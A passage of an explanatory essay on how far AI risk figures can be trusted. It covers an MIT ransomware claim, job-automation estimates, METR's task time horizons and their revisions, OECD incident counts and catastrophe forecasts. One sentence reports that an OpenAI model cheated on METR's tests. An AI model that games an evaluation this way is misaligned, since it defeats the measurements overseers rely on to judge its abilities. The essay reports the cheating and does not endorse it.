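| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

Ten groups made the 2,811 attacks in 2024, although the text describes them as all the attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,272 were all the attacks by eight of those groups. Siegel's team listed the ten groups because it associated them with AI, so a share calculated within the list can't describe ransomware in general. The team also wrote that the ten groups made almost 80% of all attacks, which would put the eight groups' share at about 65%.

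Even 65% would only be the share of attacks by groups that the researchers had labelled "AI-enabled", whether or not AI played a part in each attack.

The evidence for the labels was thin as well. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which made three quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the team cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). For Akira, the team cited a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a prediction that can't support a count for 2024. Of the eight sources, only the one for FunkSec has a title that describes the group as already AI-powered, and FunkSec made 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks.

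The wording also grew stronger as the figure was repeated. The researchers attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body of the paper, but wrote in the executive summary that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". That September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a trade site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

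In late October security researchers publicly attacked the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and by 31 October MIT had taken it offline. Techzine reports that MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports the defence that the paper did not assert a definitive global percentage, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

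The check therefore worked, and it needed only the paper's own tables and citations. It does not show that ransomware groups rarely use AI. The real share of attacks that use AI is unknown, and to find it, investigators would have to examine a sample of attacks for signs of AI.

### Are 47% or 9% of jobs at risk?

The best-known figure for AI and employment predates ChatGPT by nine years. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of American employment was at risk from computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne judged whether some occupations were fully automatable, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. Because their unit was the occupation, everyone who worked in a high-risk one counted towards the 47%.

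In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks workers do in their own jobs and estimated that 9% of jobs are at high risk of automation. They argue that counting whole occupations may overstate the risk, because people in high-risk occupations often do many tasks that are hard to automate.

Suppose a country has 1,000 bookkeepers and software can do most bookkeeping. A researcher who counts occupations adds 1,000 jobs to the total at risk. If 800 of the bookkeepers also spend much of the week advising clients, a researcher who looks at each worker's tasks might add only 200, even if both researchers agree about what the software can do.

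The figures also cover different places, since the 47% is for the United States and the 9% is an average across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. That explains little of the gap, because the task-based study's national figures range only from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria, according to the World Economic Forum's summary, *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016).

The cut-off matters as much as the unit. Frey's *Automation and the future of work* cites a later OECD study that put 14% of jobs in its highest risk group and another 32% at a risk of between 50% and 70%. Counting jobs as "at risk" above 70% therefore gives 14%, while counting them above 50% gives 46%. The 46% is close to Frey and Osborne's 47% but does not confirm it, because their figure covered only jobs at high risk.

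None of these numbers is a forecast of unemployment. Whether an employer automates a job also depends on wages, the price of the technology and what customers will accept. American employment has not fallen by anything like 47% since 2013, but that is a weak test of the estimate, because people who lose work in one occupation can find it in another.

A better test is whether the occupations rated as risky shrank more than the others. Between 2013 and 2018, Frey and Osborne's ratings added nothing to an older method that sorts jobs by how routine they are. That period ended before employers had chatbots, so the result is evidence about the ratings but very weak evidence about today's AI. Newer employment data can test the ratings again, but they don't show why an occupation is shrinking. A fall in hiring could come from AI, high interest rates or a correction after a boom.

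### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The measure is not an estimate of risk, but many people use it to judge how soon AI could do AI research without supervision. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart of time horizons helped encourage calls to slow AI development.

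METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and it has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score automatically. It began with 170 and later had 228.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the 228 tasks it uses an expert's value instead.
3. An AI system attempts each task several times.
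4. METR fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate $p$. In a research note on the method, METR (2026) gives the formula:

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for it were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives about 9 minutes at 90% success and about half a minute at 99%.

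The same system has a horizon of more than two hours or of half a minute, depending on how often it has to succeed. The half-minute is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% were broken, no AI could reach 99%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

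The 50% figure also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone planning to use it for a two-hour job would want to know which group the job belongs to.

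### How firm are METR's numbers?

METR publishes wide error bars, and its estimates have moved a good deal within them. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It also changed the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The AI systems had not changed, and the task changes caused most of the difference.

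Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, shows how much depends on choices in the analysis:

| Version of the calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As METR first published it, February 2026 | About 14.5 hours |
| After METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Corrected, using only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
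| Corrected, but treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |

The last row looks absurd because better results give the system a lower score. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fitted curve could account for those failures only by sloping gently, which pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops to 9 hours while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

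The private-task row depends on very few results. METR found that the higher score on all tasks came almost entirely from four public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the other 26. Its tests suggest that four out of five of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, there are also only 5 tasks out of 228 that take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could give only a figure of "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests.

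The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time.

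But the growth rate depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time for AI systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period from 2019, it was about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to "the original plot", though that is roughly the newer value for recent systems. The error is small, but it is similar to quoting a 2009 search figure next to a 2023 chatbot figure.

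Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found another problem with the scale. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

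METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a full day of a professional's work. Its test tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people it times are new to each task, as a newly hired contractor would be.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That average combines rates ranging from 79% for checking on training runs to about 25% for complex programming related to inference.

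Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is right that the extrapolations are a poor guide to work inside the companies. But they start from scores on another index converted into METR's units, so the gap reflects errors in the conversion as well as the difference between tidy tests and messy work.

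METR has begun to measure performance on messier tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks that November. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that AI systems are still improving exponentially on some measures but are weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

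### What makes a count of AI incidents rise?

Several organisations count events in which AI caused harm or could have. The OECD's monitor uses news articles and separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm is plausible. One of the hazards it lists is the UK government's correction of its estimate of AI's emissions.

No AI system failed in that case. A department replaced a number in a document, and a journalist wrote about it. The OECD entry justifies the label on the grounds that data centres use a lot of electricity and could plausibly worsen climate change, which was just as true before the correction. If the department had printed the higher range in 2025, there would probably have been no story about a hundredfold error and no entry, although the expected emissions would have been the same.

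The entry labels both its summary and its explanation as AI-generated. The summary compares one year's emissions with ten years' emissions, so its numbers don't match the "over 100-fold" in the headline directly above it. The OECD tells readers not to report the monitor's content as the OECD's official view.

A count of such entries depends on how many articles journalists write, how the OECD defines a hazard and how well software reads the articles. If the press wrote twice as much about AI next year, the number of entries could double with no change in harm. If entries doubled while AI use tripled, recorded harm per use would fall by a third, although a chart of entries would show a steep rise.

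The count could still be useful if researchers reported incidents separately from hazards, followed a fixed set of news outlets, and had people read a random sample of entries each year to see how many describe something an AI system did.

### Risks without a meter

Anyone can check an AI energy estimate against figures collected for other purposes, such as data centres' total electricity use, chip sales and electricity prices. Gadget Review's 0.3 kWh per ChatGPT query, for example, implies an implausibly large share of the electricity that data centres use. Outsiders could find that published per-query estimates were wrong by factors of up to about a thousand.

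Other risk figures vary in how much of this help they get:

| Figure | What can test it | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per query | Data-centre totals, chip sales, prices | The split between one company's products |
| Jobs at risk | Employment in each occupation | How many losses AI caused |
| Share of cyberattacks that use AI | Investigation of a sample of attacks | Attacks that nobody reports, and AI use that leaves no trace |
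| Extra help that AI gives an attacker | Controlled trials with harmless substitute tasks | What real attackers would do |
| Probability of a global catastrophe | Nothing directly | The probability itself |

Uplift, the extra help an attacker gets from AI, is the difference between how the attacker does with AI and without it, and only one of these happens. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, nobody can observe how the same criminal would have done without it. Estimates of the Solar API's effect had the same problem, since nobody can see which roofs would have got panels anyway, but there are plenty of similar roofs to compare. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that there are few cases to compare.

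The probability of a catastrophe is harder still to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If ten years pass without one, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%. The evidence favours the first by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Yet the forecasts differ by a factor of ten, about as much as the old and new estimates of the energy used by a ChatGPT query.

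### What can stand in for a meter

Controlled trials come closest to measuring how much AI helps people do harm. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI system or only ordinary tools, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one. The group without AI shows roughly how the other group would have done without it. METR studies uplift in a broader sense, meaning the difference AI makes to people's work. Its progress report for February 2026 lists an update on uplift and an attempt to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents' work (METR, 2026). Collecting transcripts costs less than running trials, but someone still has to guess how long the work would have taken without the agent.

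Trials need a lot of people when success is rare. Suppose 12 of 100 volunteers with a chatbot succeed, compared with 6 of 100 without one. The success rate is twice as high with the chatbot, but the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8, so the trial can't rule out that the chatbot made no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points. Even then, the result would apply only to the volunteers, AI system and task in the trial, and the task is a substitute that may be easier or harder than the dangerous one.

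Stating a range takes less work, and it stops readers from treating a guess as a measurement. The range can still mislead, because it covers only the errors the researchers thought to include. METR's intervals allow for the choice of tasks but treat the human completion times as exact. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%.

Forecasters can also make predictions that later events will settle. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her middle guess was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, soon after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If horizons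 kept doubling every 131 days from the day METR published that estimate, they would reach about 60 hours by the end of December.

A prediction like this shows others how the forecaster was thinking and how far off the forecast was, which a bare opinion does not. But it is hard to score, because the interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than Cotra's whole range. METR also warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It has since changed the tasks, so scoring the forecast fairly requires agreeing on which version of the measure it referred to. Forecasters who do well on many such questions earn some trust on questions that nobody can score, but being right about software tasks is weak evidence of being right about catastrophes.

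Corrections are easier to use when they have dates and version numbers. METR keeps a public change log that records the mistake it fixed on 3 March 2026 and shows the old estimates beside the new ones. It also publishes its analysis code and raw results, so Nguyen and Fithian, as well as a blogger, could recalculate the horizons. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which helps keep them out of AI systems' training data, so outsiders can check the statistics but have to take most of the tasks on trust.

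MIT instead removed the ransomware paper, so Gooding had to link to an Internet Archive copy to show readers what the argument was about. Removal stops new readers from finding the claim at its source, but it leaves Sivesind's article unchanged and makes the mistake harder to study. A notice on the paper's first page giving the date and reason for the correction would have served readers better.

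### Publish a rough figure early, or wait?

METR's experience is the best argument for publishing early. In March 2025 it had 170 tasks and very wide error bars. By January 2026 it had doubled the number of long tasks, and within four months the newest systems had reached the limit of what the larger set could measure. If METR had waited for a precise figure, the systems it wanted to measure would have been obsolete before it published. The early chart showed a growth rate that has held up fairly well, even though the time horizons estimated for individual systems have changed by half or more.

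Early publication can also draw out better data. Google disclosed how much energy its 2019 search had used only after Strubell's team had published an estimate that was 88 times too high. People also tend to use careless figures when no better ones are available, and the 3 Wh figure spread while OpenAI published nothing.

The case for waiting is that a wrong figure is hard to withdraw once it is published. Five-car claims were still appearing in articles about ChatGPT years after Google had corrected them, and the ransomware figure had more than six months to spread before security researchers publicly debunked it. Bad figures also reduce trust in good ones. Experts who objected to the ransomware paper told Techzine that such publications undermine confidence in cybersecurity research. And when a risk can't be measured directly, the evidence that would expose a mistaken figure may never appear.

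Waiting for better evidence is only worthwhile if that evidence can be obtained. For ransomware, Siegel's team could have taken a random sample of 100 attacks and asked investigators whether each showed signs of AI, which would have given the share among those cases to within about ten percentage points. The 80.83% was not an early version of that result, because nobody had started to measure it. No such study is possible for the probability of a catastrophe, so a forecaster gains little by waiting. The most that anyone can offer is a range with the reasons behind it, and giving a figure to a decimal place would be misleading.

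The checks are difficult to apply when evidence exists but readers can't see it. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study which suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study set off fears that AI was about to improve itself without human help. METR had reason to publish, because a doubling would matter greatly to governments, and Anthropic presumably had reason to keep the details private. But outsiders can't trace the factor of two to its source or learn what it measures, and they have no total to compare it with. METR could give an independent reviewer the full version and publish the reviewer's opinion of the number. Readers could then rely on someone other than METR and Anthropic, though they still couldn't repeat the calculation.
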